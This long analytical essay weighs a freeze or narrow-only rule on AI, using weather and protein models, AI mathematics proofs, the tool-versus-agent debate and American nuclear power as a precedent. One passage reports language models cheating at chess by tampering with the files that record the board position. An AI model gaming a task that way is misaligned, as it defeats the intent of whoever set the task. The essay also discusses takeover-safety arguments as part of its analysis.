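Weather forecasting, like protein folding, suits narrow AI because the task is clear and there are decades of data. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which supplies forecasts to national weather services, put an AI model called AIFS into regular operation in February 2025.

A conventional forecast divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. AIFS learns from past weather how the atmosphere usually changes over six hours, then repeats that step to forecast several days ahead. The centre reported that AIFS was up to 20% more accurate than its physics-based model on some measures, including the paths of tropical cyclones, and used about 1,000 times less energy per forecast. However, AIFS has a coarser grid, with points about 30 kilometres apart instead of nine. It also relies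 on the conventional system, which combines satellite, balloon and ground measurements into a picture of the current weather, so the centre runs both.

Narrow AI can bring large benefits quickly when few other steps stand between a prediction and its use. People can use a better forecast the day it comes out, but a better protein structure may take 15 years to help a patient.

A freeze that also stopped the centre from retraining AIFS could slowly make the forecasts worse, because the climate is changing. A model trained only on weather before 2026 would probably become less reliable by the 2040s. A sensible freeze would have to let developers update old models with new data.

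### More papers on fewer topics

Narrow tools might also make science less varied. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI and checked its classifications against those of human experts. The model identified about 311,000 such papers, or 0.75% of the total.

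Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. They also became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier. But the AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics and led to 22% less engagement between scientists.

Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by turning each paper into a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar topics lie close together. They then compared how widely the points spread in samples of AI papers and of other papers. So the 4.63% means that AI papers are more alike than other papers. The range of topics across science as a whole can't have shrunk by that much, since fewer than one paper in a hundred used AI. The effect could become important if most scientists adopted AI, because AI users seem to cluster around topics with plenty of data.

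The threefold difference in papers is surely too large to be the effect of AI alone. Ambitious scientists with big laboratories are more likely to try new methods, and they publish more anyway. Hao and colleagues still found an advantage for AI users among scientists with similar early careers. But AlphaFold, probably the most successful scientific AI of its time, was associated with only 2.5% more papers per researcher.

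AlphaFold also seems to have widened the range of research by drawing biologists to neglected proteins. *Does artificial intelligence advance science?* (2026) likewise found that papers using AI tend to be more novel and get more citations, though this depends on how scientists use it. AlphaFold may have widened research because it provided free information about millions of obscure proteins. A tool that only analyses existing data is more likely to keep scientists on topics that already have data.

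### The argument from slow adoption

If useful AI takes decades to spread, many of its benefits would still be to come after a freeze. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, provides the main support for this view. They distinguish between inventing a method, developing products that use it, and spreading those products through the economy. The last step is slow because people have to learn new skills, companies have to reorganise, and regulators have to decide what is safe. Electricity, which Bernstein and Cummings also compare with AI, took about 40 years to bring its full benefits to factories because owners had to redesign whole buildings around electric motors.

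Narayanan and Kapoor note that about 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. People use it more now, but a large share of adults can use a technology long before it changes most of their work.

AlphaFold has spread quickly for a scientific tool but could still be used much more widely. By 2024 only about 2% of papers on proteins cited its main publications, though Hill and Stein suspect that many users didn't cite them. The Innovation Growth Lab found in 2025 that the growth of AlphaFold's reach was still accelerating, while other advances from the same period had levelled off. Like Ralston, Aguirre thinks people have "only scratched the surface" of what current AI systems can do.

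If today's AI made the economy 10% more productive over 20 years, as everyone learned to use it well, growth would be about 0.5 percentage points higher each year until the mid-2040s. That is more than the 0.33% a year the growth model predicts in the long run if the number of researchers grows by 1% a year. Nobody knows whether 10% is right. Even a gain of that size would make the first decades of a freeze much easier to live with, but growth would fall back afterwards.

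The comparison with electricity also has a weakness. Electric motors and power stations kept getting better and cheaper during those 40 years, which is partly why factories kept buying them. If engineers had stopped improving them in 1885, many factories might have stayed with steam. Similarly, some companies that don't use AI today are waiting for it to become more reliable, and a freeze could leave them waiting indefinitely. The benefits of slow adoption would then be smaller than the history of electricity suggests.

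Narayanan and Kapoor think slow adoption gives society time to adapt, so drastic limits on AI are unnecessary. Someone who fears a sudden loss of control can accept their account of how products spread and still want a freeze, because a dangerous system might do harm before most companies had bought it.

### The next AlphaFold

AlphaFold came from well-funded AI research, and a strict freeze would have prevented it. A freeze today would keep AlphaFold 2 and its database of more than 200 million predicted structures but stop work on better versions. If governments had frozen AI in 2021, chemists would not have two later systems. AlphaFold 3, which followed in 2024, can also predict how proteins interact with DNA and drug molecules. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced a system that was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of how drug molecules fit into proteins.

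A narrow-only rule would allow both, and so might a freeze with Barnett's exemption for small or safe training runs. But a narrow-only rule could still slow such work, because AlphaFold borrowed many of its ideas from other kinds of AI. Its designers took a method from language models for relating distant parts of a sequence. They also trained it to fill in hidden amino acids, much as Google's language model BERT learned to fill in missing words. Researchers could keep using existing ideas, but if the rule ended research on general systems, they would have fewer new ones to borrow.

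Narrow systems are also getting harder to distinguish from general ones. Isomorphic Labs now combines its prediction models with agents that, it says, "navigate and reason over highly complex biological systems". A strict rule might forbid the agents while allowing the models, which could be a serious loss because choosing the right protein is one of the steps that AlphaFold leaves to people. In mathematics, general systems have already overtaken specialised ones.

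Narrow AI can be dangerous too. A program that predicts whether a molecule is poisonous helps chemists make safer drugs, but someone else could use it to look for poisons. Tools for designing proteins raise similar concerns. DeepMind and its partners left viral proteins out of their public database for safety reasons, so vaccine researchers couldn't look up those structures there either. Aguirre accepts that a tool is not "inherently safe" and compares it to a chainsaw, which can hurt people but, unlike a pet tiger, doesn't act on its own. He wants strict limits on the public release of powerful systems, because users can often remove the safeguards. A narrow-only rule would still need controls on who can use the most dangerous biology tools.

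## Competition mathematics: why general systems overtook specialised ones

Until 2024 the best AI systems for proving theorems did nothing else. Since then general-purpose language models have caught up with them and gone on to solve famous research problems. Biologists still need a specialised system to predict a protein's structure, but if most fields follow mathematics, a society that allows only narrow AI will have to keep turning down better tools, and companies will have good reasons to get around the rule.

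### Silver in 2024, gold in 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly competition for secondary-school students. Contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours each to solve six problems, as Scientific American's *AI Reaches Silver-Medal Level at This Year's Math Olympiad* (2024) explains, and each problem is worth seven points. In 2024 Google DeepMind tried the problems with two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which it introduced in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024).

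AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language so precise that a computer can check every step. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's latest AI models might bring us one step closer*, it combines a language model with AlphaZero, the method DeepMind had used for chess and Go. AlphaProof treats a proof as a game in which each move is a logical step, and it wins when Lean accepts the whole proof. It works roughly like this:

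1. Before the contest, a language model translated about a million problems into Lean, many of them in several versions, to give AlphaProof something to practise on.
2. For each problem, a neural network suggests possible next steps and estimates which are the most promising.
3. A search program tries them, and Lean rejects any that are invalid.
4. When the search finds a complete proof, the network trains on it and makes better suggestions next time.
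5. If a contest problem is too hard, AlphaProof generates many variations of it, practises on those and then returns to the original.

AlphaGeometry 2 pairs a language model with a program that uses fixed rules to work out everything that follows from a diagram. When the program gets stuck, the language model suggests drawing an extra point or line, and the program tries again.

People first translated all six problems by hand from the wording the students saw into formal language for the two systems. AlphaGeometry 2 then solved its problem in 19 seconds. AlphaProof solved one problem within minutes but needed up to three days for others. It also solved the hardest problem of the year, which only five students solved. Together they solved four problems and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 contestants won. Nover points out that the AI had unlimited time.

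A year later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reached the gold-medal score with a general-purpose language model that both read the problems and wrote its proofs in English.

| | 2024: AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 2025: general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Score | 28 | 35 |
| Score needed for gold | 29 | 35 |
| Longest time on a problem | up to three days | within the students' sessions |
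| Language of the problems | formal, translated by hand | English |

DeepMind had given its model some help, including a collection of good solutions and general tips on Olympiad problems. Specialised systems were also still improving. Aristotle, a system from the start-up Harmonic that also writes its proofs in Lean, matched the general models in 2025 by solving five of the six problems. The general models' advantage that year was that nobody had to translate anything for them, and that the same kind of model could also do unrelated tasks, such as explaining a tax form.

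### The proofs of 2026

Olympiad problems have known solutions that a clever teenager can find in an afternoon. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős posed a problem with no known solution, asking how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number could grow only slightly faster than *n*. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved this by constructing arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Even with so small a δ, the number of pairs per point grows much faster than Erdős thought possible.

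OpenAI (2026) describes the model as general-purpose, and says it neither trained the model specifically for mathematics nor set it up for this problem. The company was testing it on a collection of Erdős's questions. This is the clearest case of a general system making a discovery without a specialised one.

OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations took much more organisation. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company ran about 10,000 agents at once, using an unreleased model more capable than GPT-6 Astra. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Researchers told separate groups of agents to try to prove or disprove the conjecture, gave them a solution that other agents had just found to a related problem, and passed useful ideas between groups. The agents finished after 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another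 17 to translate the proof into Lean and check it. OpenAI doesn't say outright that the new model was general-purpose, but it mentions no special mathematical training and describes mathematics as only one of the areas where the model did well.

The Riemann hypothesis is a claim from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In August, Anthropic asked an unreleased research version of Claude to prove it. Claude failed, but showed that at least 67.2% of the relevant zeros are where Riemann said they should be, up from 41.6%. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and used 60 copies of itself to check its approaches, while the people overseeing it did little except encourage it. The mathematician James Maynard saw no way to extend these approaches to prove the hypothesis itself.

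Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof on 20 November and credited Claude as his partner. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge says that he had the idea of combining two methods from a simpler setting and found the right place to apply them, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, stresses Alpöge's contribution in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026). He thinks current AI couldn't have found the proof without months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician. The two accounts are compatible,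 and both describe Claude as more like a collaborator than a tool for calculation.

Claude is a general-purpose model, although Anthropic may have given the version that Alpöge used extra training in mathematics. Specialised software checked the proof. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far too long for anyone to read in a day, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the day after its release. Volunteers confirmed that the proof's final statement matched the standard wording of the hypothesis, then ran the proof through several independent checking programs. These programs can't find a proof, but they let mathematicians trust one that no human has read.

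Companies have spent far more on general models than anyone has spent on a system that only does mathematics, so this history doesn't show that specialised systems would have failed. A model trained only on mathematics might have proved the same theorems with a similar budget, but nobody has offered to pay for one.

### Why generality pays

General models have two advantages that they would still have in a fairer contest. First, skills learned in one field can help in another. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture took its main ideas from algebraic number theory, which studies extensions of the ordinary whole numbers. Geometers knew the problem and number theorists knew the tools, but hardly anyone had expected those tools to matter for points on a flat surface. A model trained on both literatures can make such a connection more easily.

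Experiments also support this kind of transfer. In *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), Aryabumi and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Cohere, trained language models with and without computer code in their training data. The code improved the models' reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8%. But *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), by Huan and colleagues, compared more than 20 models and found that many that were good at mathematics had gained little elsewhere. Models trained by trial and reward transferred their skills better than models trained to copy worked solutions.

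People disagree about how far the skill transfers. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including AI research. Williams thinks the skill might not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming, so a model could prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Even if Williams is right, general models would still have a big advantage in programming, where much of the money is.

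The second advantage is that a general model can spread its cost over many uses. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research in the four months before GPT-5. If people use such a model for 10,000 kinds of work, each kind accounts for only $500,000 of that cost. Few companies could build a good specialised system for so little. A firm that needs to compare Portuguese shipping contracts will probably never have a system of its own, but it can start using a chatbot the same day.

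The same arithmetic applied to the Navier–Stokes proof, because OpenAI already had the model for other reasons and only had to pay to run it. OpenAI's executives put the proof's cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculates that the text OpenAI's agents produced on all the problems they tried would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share of that is about $6.5 million. This is more than six times the $1 million prize, which OpenAI doesn't intend to claim and which nobody would develop a new AI system to win.

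### Tools that turned into agents

Some people have hoped for a middle way, in which AI is general enough to answer any question but does not act on its own. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a critique of the organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His model was Google Maps, which shows the driver the best route and some alternatives but does not drive the car. Karnofsky thought developers could build much more powerful "tool AI" that worked the same way, and would probably do so before anyone built a powerful agent. People could then use the tool to learn how to make agents safe.

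Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the institute, replied that route planning is an unusually easy case. Drivers care about a few things, such as time and tolls, and can quickly see whether a route is sensible. A program asked for a plan to cure cancer would have to search an enormous number of plans, predict what each would do and choose a few consequences to mention, since nobody could read them all. It couldn't choose well unless it knew what people would consider a disaster. Much of the difficulty of building a safe agent would therefore remain, even if a human carried out the plan.

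The writer Gwern Branwen raised a different problem in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that even if tools are safer, they will lose to agents for two reasons. Agents can act without waiting for a person, whereas a share-trading program that needed approval for every trade would be too late. Agents can also become more intelligent because they can choose what to learn from, just as a student who picks exercises on the topics they find hardest will learn faster than one who gets exercises at random.

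AlphaProof fits the second half of Gwern's argument, since it does better when it makes up its own practice problems. But AlphaProof only does mathematics. Choosing what to learn from makes a system more capable without making it general, so this part of the argument is a problem for people who want only passive tools, but much less of a problem for a narrow-only rule that allows specialised systems to train themselves.

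Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, gave the most detailed answer in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that many bounded services could together do everything a general agent could. One service might design a bridge, another test the design against high winds and a third order the steel. Each would stop when its job was finished, and none would need long-term goals. Other services would develop new ones as people needed them. This might be safer than a single agent, but it is hardly "dumb AI", because it includes automated AI research, which a freeze would forbid.

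Programming offers a good test of all four views. In 2021 GitHub released Copilot, which suggested the next few lines of code for a programmer to accept or reject. It was a tool in Karnofsky's sense. By 2025 programmers could give a whole task to an agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Under the surface there was still a language model that produced text, inside a fairly simple loop:

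1. The program shows the model the task and a record of everything done so far.
2. The model writes a command, such as one that opens a file or runs a test.
3. The program carries out the command and adds the result to the record.
4. The loop repeats until the model writes that it has finished.

Developers also trained the models by trial and reward to do this well, but the basic change from tool to agent took very little code.

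Karnofsky was right that tools would come before agents, but they came only about four years earlier, and nobody used them in that time to make agents safe. Gwern was right that customers would buy agents. A user can still tell an agent to ask permission before every command, but then loses most of the time it saves.

Drexler was partly right. Agents usually work on a bounded task and then stop, and companies often divide a big job among many of them, as OpenAI did with its 10,000. But those agents all ran on the same general model with different instructions, not as separate specialised services, presumably because that was cheaper than building thousands of specialists.

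The loop also undermines a popular safety argument. *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, an entry in an essay competition on the future of AI, proposes to rule out a takeover by freezing a network's parameters once it is in use. The essay argues that a frozen network can't carry out a plan with several stages because it can't form new memories of which stages it has completed. Most of today's coding agents also have frozen parameters, but they carry out long plans because the program around them records what they have done.

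This also matters for a freeze on research. If governments stopped the training of new models but left other software alone, developers could still write better loops, give agents better records and coordinate more of them. Old models would keep getting somewhat more capable. A freeze that allowed this would be weaker than it looked, but preventing it would mean regulating ordinary programming.

### Where specialised systems still win

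The author also bets that, with the same data and computing power, 1,000 different narrow networks would beat one general system at any real business or military goal. A general system takes longer to train, needs more checks and wastes computation on abilities the job doesn't require. The author expects people to prove that AGI is possible and then not bother with it.

Chess suggests that specialised systems can regain a lead from more general ones, at least in a game with fixed rules and perfect information. Stockfish, a free chess program that runs on a phone, is far better than any human and uses a tiny fraction of the computation of a large language model. In 2017 the version of Stockfish then in use lost to AlphaZero, which had learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by a single method. Stockfish's developers later added a small neural network, an idea they took from a shogi program,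 and Stockfish has been the strongest widely used engine for years.

General models can get around such defeats by running the specialised program themselves. An agent doesn't need to be good at chess if it can run Stockfish, or at predicting protein structures if it can run AlphaFold. But when Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, told language models to beat Stockfish in 2025, some of them tried to cheat by tampering with the files that recorded the position of the pieces. Stockfish can't do this because it can only choose chess moves, and that limit is a good part of the case for narrow AI.

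Cost is often a better reason to specialise than performance. Suppose a company pays two cents each time a general model sorts a document. A specialised program would cost $2 million to develop but only a tenth of a cent per document. It pays for itself after

$2,000,000 ÷ ($0.020 − $0.001) ≈ 105 million documents.

A large bank or an email provider might handle that many in a month, so it should build the specialised program. A law firm would never reach that number. This suggests that narrow systems will keep the few tasks that people repeat billions of times, such as filtering spam, while general systems take the very large number of rarer tasks. The essay can therefore be right about many individual jobs and still be wrong that nobody will bother with general AI.

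Driving seems like the best case for specialisation, since a robotaxi has one job and must react in a fraction of a second, too fast to wait for a distant data centre. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has driven more than 100 million miles without anyone at the wheel. By its own count, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places.

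But Waymo no longer develops its driving system separately from general AI. In December 2025 it described a large driving model with two main parts. One quickly combines data from cameras, lasers and radar. The other is a language model based on Google's general-purpose Gemini, which helps in rare situations that the system might misjudge from sensor data alone. If a vehicle ahead is on fire, for instance, the next lane may be clear but still a bad place to go. Waymo then trains smaller models to imitate the large one and runs them in the car. In 2026 it also began creating simulated roads with a version of Genie 3, a general DeepMind model that generates interactive worlds.

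The car is still narrow, because it can't do anything except drive. A rule that covered only the finished product would allow it, but one that also covered the systems used to develop it might not. Waymo would then have to find another way to teach its cars about burning vehicles.

### Enforcing a rule that customers dislike

Companies will therefore keep moving towards general systems unless someone stops them. A narrow-only rule can't rely on specialised products winning in the market, the outcome hoped for in the essay. It needs inspectors, penalties and a definition of generality that a court can apply. Aguirre and others have tried to supply such a definition.

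A company could easily try to evade the rule by selling a "contract assistant" that is really a general model told to discuss only contracts. Users would soon discover that it could also write code if they asked in the right way. The company might even have built it in good faith, since adapting a general model is usually the cheapest way to make a narrow product. A serious rule would have to cover the underlying model as well as the product.

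Enforcement is still possible. Oil companies put lead in petrol for decades because it was a cheap way to stop engines from knocking, and they fought hard to keep it. Governments banned it anyway, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars. However, lead was easier to ban because drivers hardly noticed the difference at the pump and a chemist can measure the lead in a litre of petrol in minutes. There is no agreed test for how general a model is.

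Mathematicians would notice a narrow-only rule, but it could let them keep Lean and AlphaProof, and even develop a much larger system that did only mathematics. Nobody knows whether such a system could have proved the Riemann hypothesis, though governments could find out by paying for one. The firm with the Portuguese shipping contracts, however, may have no specialised substitute it can afford. Governments adopting the rule now would have to take away a product the firm uses every day, which they would not have had to do in 2020, when the firm had never seen it.

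## American nuclear power: what happened when a technology was held back

No government has yet held back general-purpose AI, so the best evidence of what might happen if one did comes from other technologies. American nuclear power is a useful case because experts once expected it to transform the economy. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then promoted and regulated reactors, forecast that they would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, but they supplied about 20% that year.

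### The end of new orders

American utilities and government agencies ordered 259 reactors between 1953 and 2003 and cancelled 124 of them. The yearly figures in the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* show how abruptly the orders stopped:

| Period | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Reactors in service at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–1965 | 29 | 0 | 13 |
| 1966–1974 | 217 | 16 | 55 |
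| 1975–1978 | 13 | 37 | 70 |
| 1979–2003 | 0 | 71 | 104 |

Orders peaked at 42 in 1973 and fell to four in 1975. After 1978 nobody ordered another reactor for the rest of the century.

Reactors also became much slower and more expensive to build. Pielke (2026) reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that construction took 40 to 60 months in the 1960s but often 150 to 200 months by the late 1970s. The "overnight cost", which is what a plant would cost if it were built overnight with no interest to pay, rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt to nearly $11,000, in 2010 dollars. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor, that is an increase from $1 billion to almost $11 billion.

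The delays also added interest. If a utility borrows at 8% and spends the money evenly over five years, interest adds about 23% to the bill by the time the plant opens. If the spending is spread over 15 years, interest adds about 93%.

### Regulation or falling demand?

Many people blame regulators. The number of official guides to acceptable reactor design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, according to *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) from IFP, an American think tank. New rules often applied to plants already half built. If a pipe has to pass through a steel beam, an engineer can easily allow for it on paper. Once the beam is in place, workers may have to cut it, strengthen it or move the whole pipe system while other crews wait. At one Californian plant, builders recorded the exact location of every foot of safety-related wire and the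 names of the crew who installed it.

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 made this worse. Reactors under construction at the time had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones and took 2.2 times as long to build, according to Pielke, who uses data from *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016).

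But the accident at Three Mile Island didn't cause the collapse in orders, which happened four years earlier. American electricity generation had doubled between 1963 and 1973. It grew by only about 25% in the ten years after the 1973 oil crisis, so utilities no longer needed most of the plants they had ordered. High inflation also made it hard for them to borrow. By the end of September 1974 they had postponed 70 reactors, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in a reply to Lovering and colleagues, point out that 40% of all cancellations came before the accident.

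Poor management played a part too. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. Some of this was a response to new safety rules. But a survey of workers at six plants found them unproductive for 75% of their hours, often because they lacked tools or materials, or because another crew was in the way.

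Eash-Gates and colleagues also tried to measure the effect of regulation directly. They attribute about 30% of the rise in the cost of the containment building, the airtight shell around the reactor, to safety staff interrupting the work. IFP overgeneralizes by applying this figure to the whole plant, since the direct cost of the containment building was only 3 to 4% of the total.

Pielke thinks the cost increase was a policy choice, because South Korea cut its overnight costs about 40% by building one standard design repeatedly. Koomey and colleagues reply that the Korean figures come from the country's own nuclear utility and that nobody has audited them. They add that costs rose in almost every other country from the 1970s on.

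Most likely, weak demand ended the orders and high costs, partly due to regulation, kept them from coming back. This makes the case less encouraging for advocates of an AI freeze. American regulators made reactors more expensive just as customers were losing interest in them, whereas a freeze in 2026 would have to hold while demand for AI grew every month.

### The companies and their reactors

The companies that had bet on growth lost a lot of money. Power Magazine reports that by 1983 utilities had spent an estimated $10 billion on reactors they later scrapped. In Washington State, the estimated cost of a group of plants rose from $4.1 billion to over $24 billion. The utility cancelled several of them and defaulted on $2 billion of bonds.

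The finished reactors kept running, however, and utilities completed many that they had already started, so the number in service rose from 70 in 1978 to 112 in 1990. Between 1990 and 2000 the number fell by eight, but the reactors produced 31% more electricity because operators learned to run them with much less downtime. They generated 66% of their maximum possible output in 1990 and 88% in 2000.

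This is good evidence against the claim that people lose a technology when its makers stop selling new versions. It also supports Ralston's hope that people could get much more out of existing AI models. But *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) found that many democracies kept reactors running past their planned retirement dates, and that these reactors were more likely to have accidents. Under a freeze, people would similarly depend for decades on models with flaws that developers might otherwise have fixed in the next version.

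American restraint seems to have slowed reactor design elsewhere. In *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, points out that even "new" types of reactor are old ideas. China's experimental molten-salt reactor, for example, follows one that ran in Tennessee from 1965 to 1969. But engineers have improved the old types considerably. Westinghouse's AP1000 can cool itself in an emergency with little help from its operators, though its thicker steel shell also made it more expensive.

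Lower sales probably caused part of the slowdown. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates*, calculates that American overnight costs fell by 23% with each doubling of the world's total reactor capacity until about 1967, then rose by 94% with each doubling. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* argues that when companies build fewer reactors, they have fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely.

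Other countries kept building reactors. France built most of its reactors after American orders had stopped, and China's nuclear output grew from almost nothing in the early 1990s to 62% of America's in 2025. The United States slowed the technology down, but the main effect was that it gave up its own lead.

### Heninger's argument: growth continued elsewhere

American regulators made nuclear reactors too expensive to build, but the economy grew through other industries, and output roughly tripled between 1978 and 2023. Heninger asks what someone in 1978 would have thought if told that the United States would open no new nuclear plants until 2023. They might have expected a nuclear war, an economic collapse or a police state. He admits that the dates are slightly unfair, because utilities were still finishing older projects.

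Heninger thinks people who predict disaster without AGI are making the same mistake. His examples include Scott Alexander's grim forecast for a world without AI and a remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman that humanity must either make AGI go well or "wait for the asteroid to hit". Heninger expects a duller future, in which rules stifle one field and people keep making progress in the others. He notes that the information sector, which includes newspapers and television as well as software, produces only 5.5% of American output.

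How much did the United States lose? AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), also by Heninger, gives a rough estimate. It supposes that under better rules, nuclear electricity could have cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal, and that reactors could have taken over another 20% of the 4,000 terawatt-hours the country generates each year:

4,000 TWh × 20% = 800 TWh

800 TWh × $20 per MWh = $16 billion a year

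That is about 0.06% of American GDP. If the reactors had replaced gas instead of coal, the saving would have been close to zero. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, most people would not have noticed.

But the 5.5% figure may understate AI's importance. Critics of a freeze care about AI mainly because it could speed up research in every industry, including those Heninger expects to carry on without it. Cheap electricity also helps every industry, but it doesn't do the work of scientists.

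Most of his historical examples of restraint cover about 50 years. He considers them useful evidence that a pause could last 100 years, but not that one could last 1,000.

### Manheim's argument: coal filled the gap

GDP doesn't capture the increase in coal burning. In *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, David Manheim criticises the assumption that if a technology stays the same, society will too, a mistake he credits the writer Lewis Anslow with identifying. Opponents of nuclear power weren't campaigning for coal, but Americans kept using more electricity, and utilities burned more coal to supply it. Coal generation roughly doubled between 1978 and 2005.

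Coal smoke kills people through heart and lung disease. AI Impacts uses estimates of 25 deaths per terawatt-hour for coal, three for gas and 0.03 for nuclear power. For the same 800 terawatt-hours a year, this gives:

| Source of the electricity | Deaths per year |
|---|---|
| Coal | 800 × 25 = 20,000 |
| Gas | 800 × 3 = 2,400 |
| Nuclear | 800 × 0.03 = 24 |

The restraint therefore led to roughly 2,000 to 20,000 deaths a year, depending on which power sources the reactors would have replaced. The upper figure is probably too high for recent years, because coal supplied only about 20% of American electricity by 2022, and reactors would have had to replace all of that coal power to prevent so many deaths.

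Makarin and colleagues give a much higher estimate, calculating that Americans lost 141 million years of life because nuclear construction slowed after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. They assumed the number of plants would have kept growing as before, used satellite data to estimate how much each plant reduces air pollution, and converted the extra pollution into lost years of life. Over 38 years, the total averages 3.7 million years of life annually, or about 370,000 deaths a year if each victim lost ten years, which is hard to believe. American utilities had also stopped ordering reactors eight years before Chernobyl, so the accident can't have caused most of the American slowdown. Makarin and colleagues themselves warn against taking the number literally.

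Estimates of extra carbon emissions vary just as much. Lang estimates more nuclear power could have avoided up to 174 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide worldwide by 2015, but he assumes the rapid expansion of 1960 to 1976 would have continued for another four decades. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New Nuclear Age* puts the figure since 1991 at 28.9 billion tonnes.

Germany offers firmer evidence because it closed reactors that were already running. According to a study that AI Impacts cites, shutting about half of them after the Fukushima accident in 2011 caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The closures also raised operating costs by $1.6 billion a year, while the savings on nuclear waste and accident risk were worth about $0.2 billion.

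Manheim applies the same reasoning to AI. If research stopped today, existing models would still spread disinformation and take over people's work, but society would lose the productivity gains that might have paid for a basic income. He says that stopping and continuing both carry risks that people have to compare, and he doesn't conclude that research should continue.

Heninger and Manheim can both be right, because a country can triple its output while thousands of people die each year from an avoidable cause. The AI equivalent of coal might be a disease that better models would have helped to cure. But coal did its damage because people needed electricity and had a dirty way to get it. A company that can't have a better chatbot will probably keep the old one or hire someone, and neither is as harmful as a coal plant.

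### How far the comparison with AI goes

Nuclear power was easy to give up because it had good substitutes. A fridge runs just as well on electricity from coal. Older AI models may be good enough for most office work, but in the growth model nothing else could add researchers as quickly as advanced AI.

Reactors are also hard to hide. Building one can employ 5,000 people for years, while a data centre that trains an AI model may look just like one that updates a search engine, as AI Impacts notes. Plans for a freeze therefore rely on monitoring chips.

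Secretly breaking a restriction would also bring a bigger advantage with AI. A company that secretly trained a better model could use it to develop the next one, whereas a country that secretly built a reactor would gain only that reactor's electricity, not help in designing a better one. AI Impacts points out that if a single system could endanger everyone, restraint as successful as that on nuclear power would still not be enough. When the United States stopped building reactors, Americans were no less safe from their own reactors because China continued, but stopping alone wouldn't protect them from a superintelligence built elsewhere.

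Money could be another difference. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which no utility can charge for, while AI companies can charge for most of what they provide. Nuclear power also had rich opponents. Makarin and colleagues found that fossil-fuel companies raised their campaign donations by about 40% relative to other firms in the election cycle of the Chernobyl accident. After the accident, members of Congress who received more of this money voted against nuclear power more often. By contrast, the richest companies would mostly oppose an AI freeze.

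American restraint on nuclear power has started to weaken now that large customers, including AI companies, want reactors again. C3 Newsmag reports that Constellation Energy agreed to reopen the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island and sell all its electricity to Microsoft, while Amazon is investing in small reactors in Virginia and Washington State.

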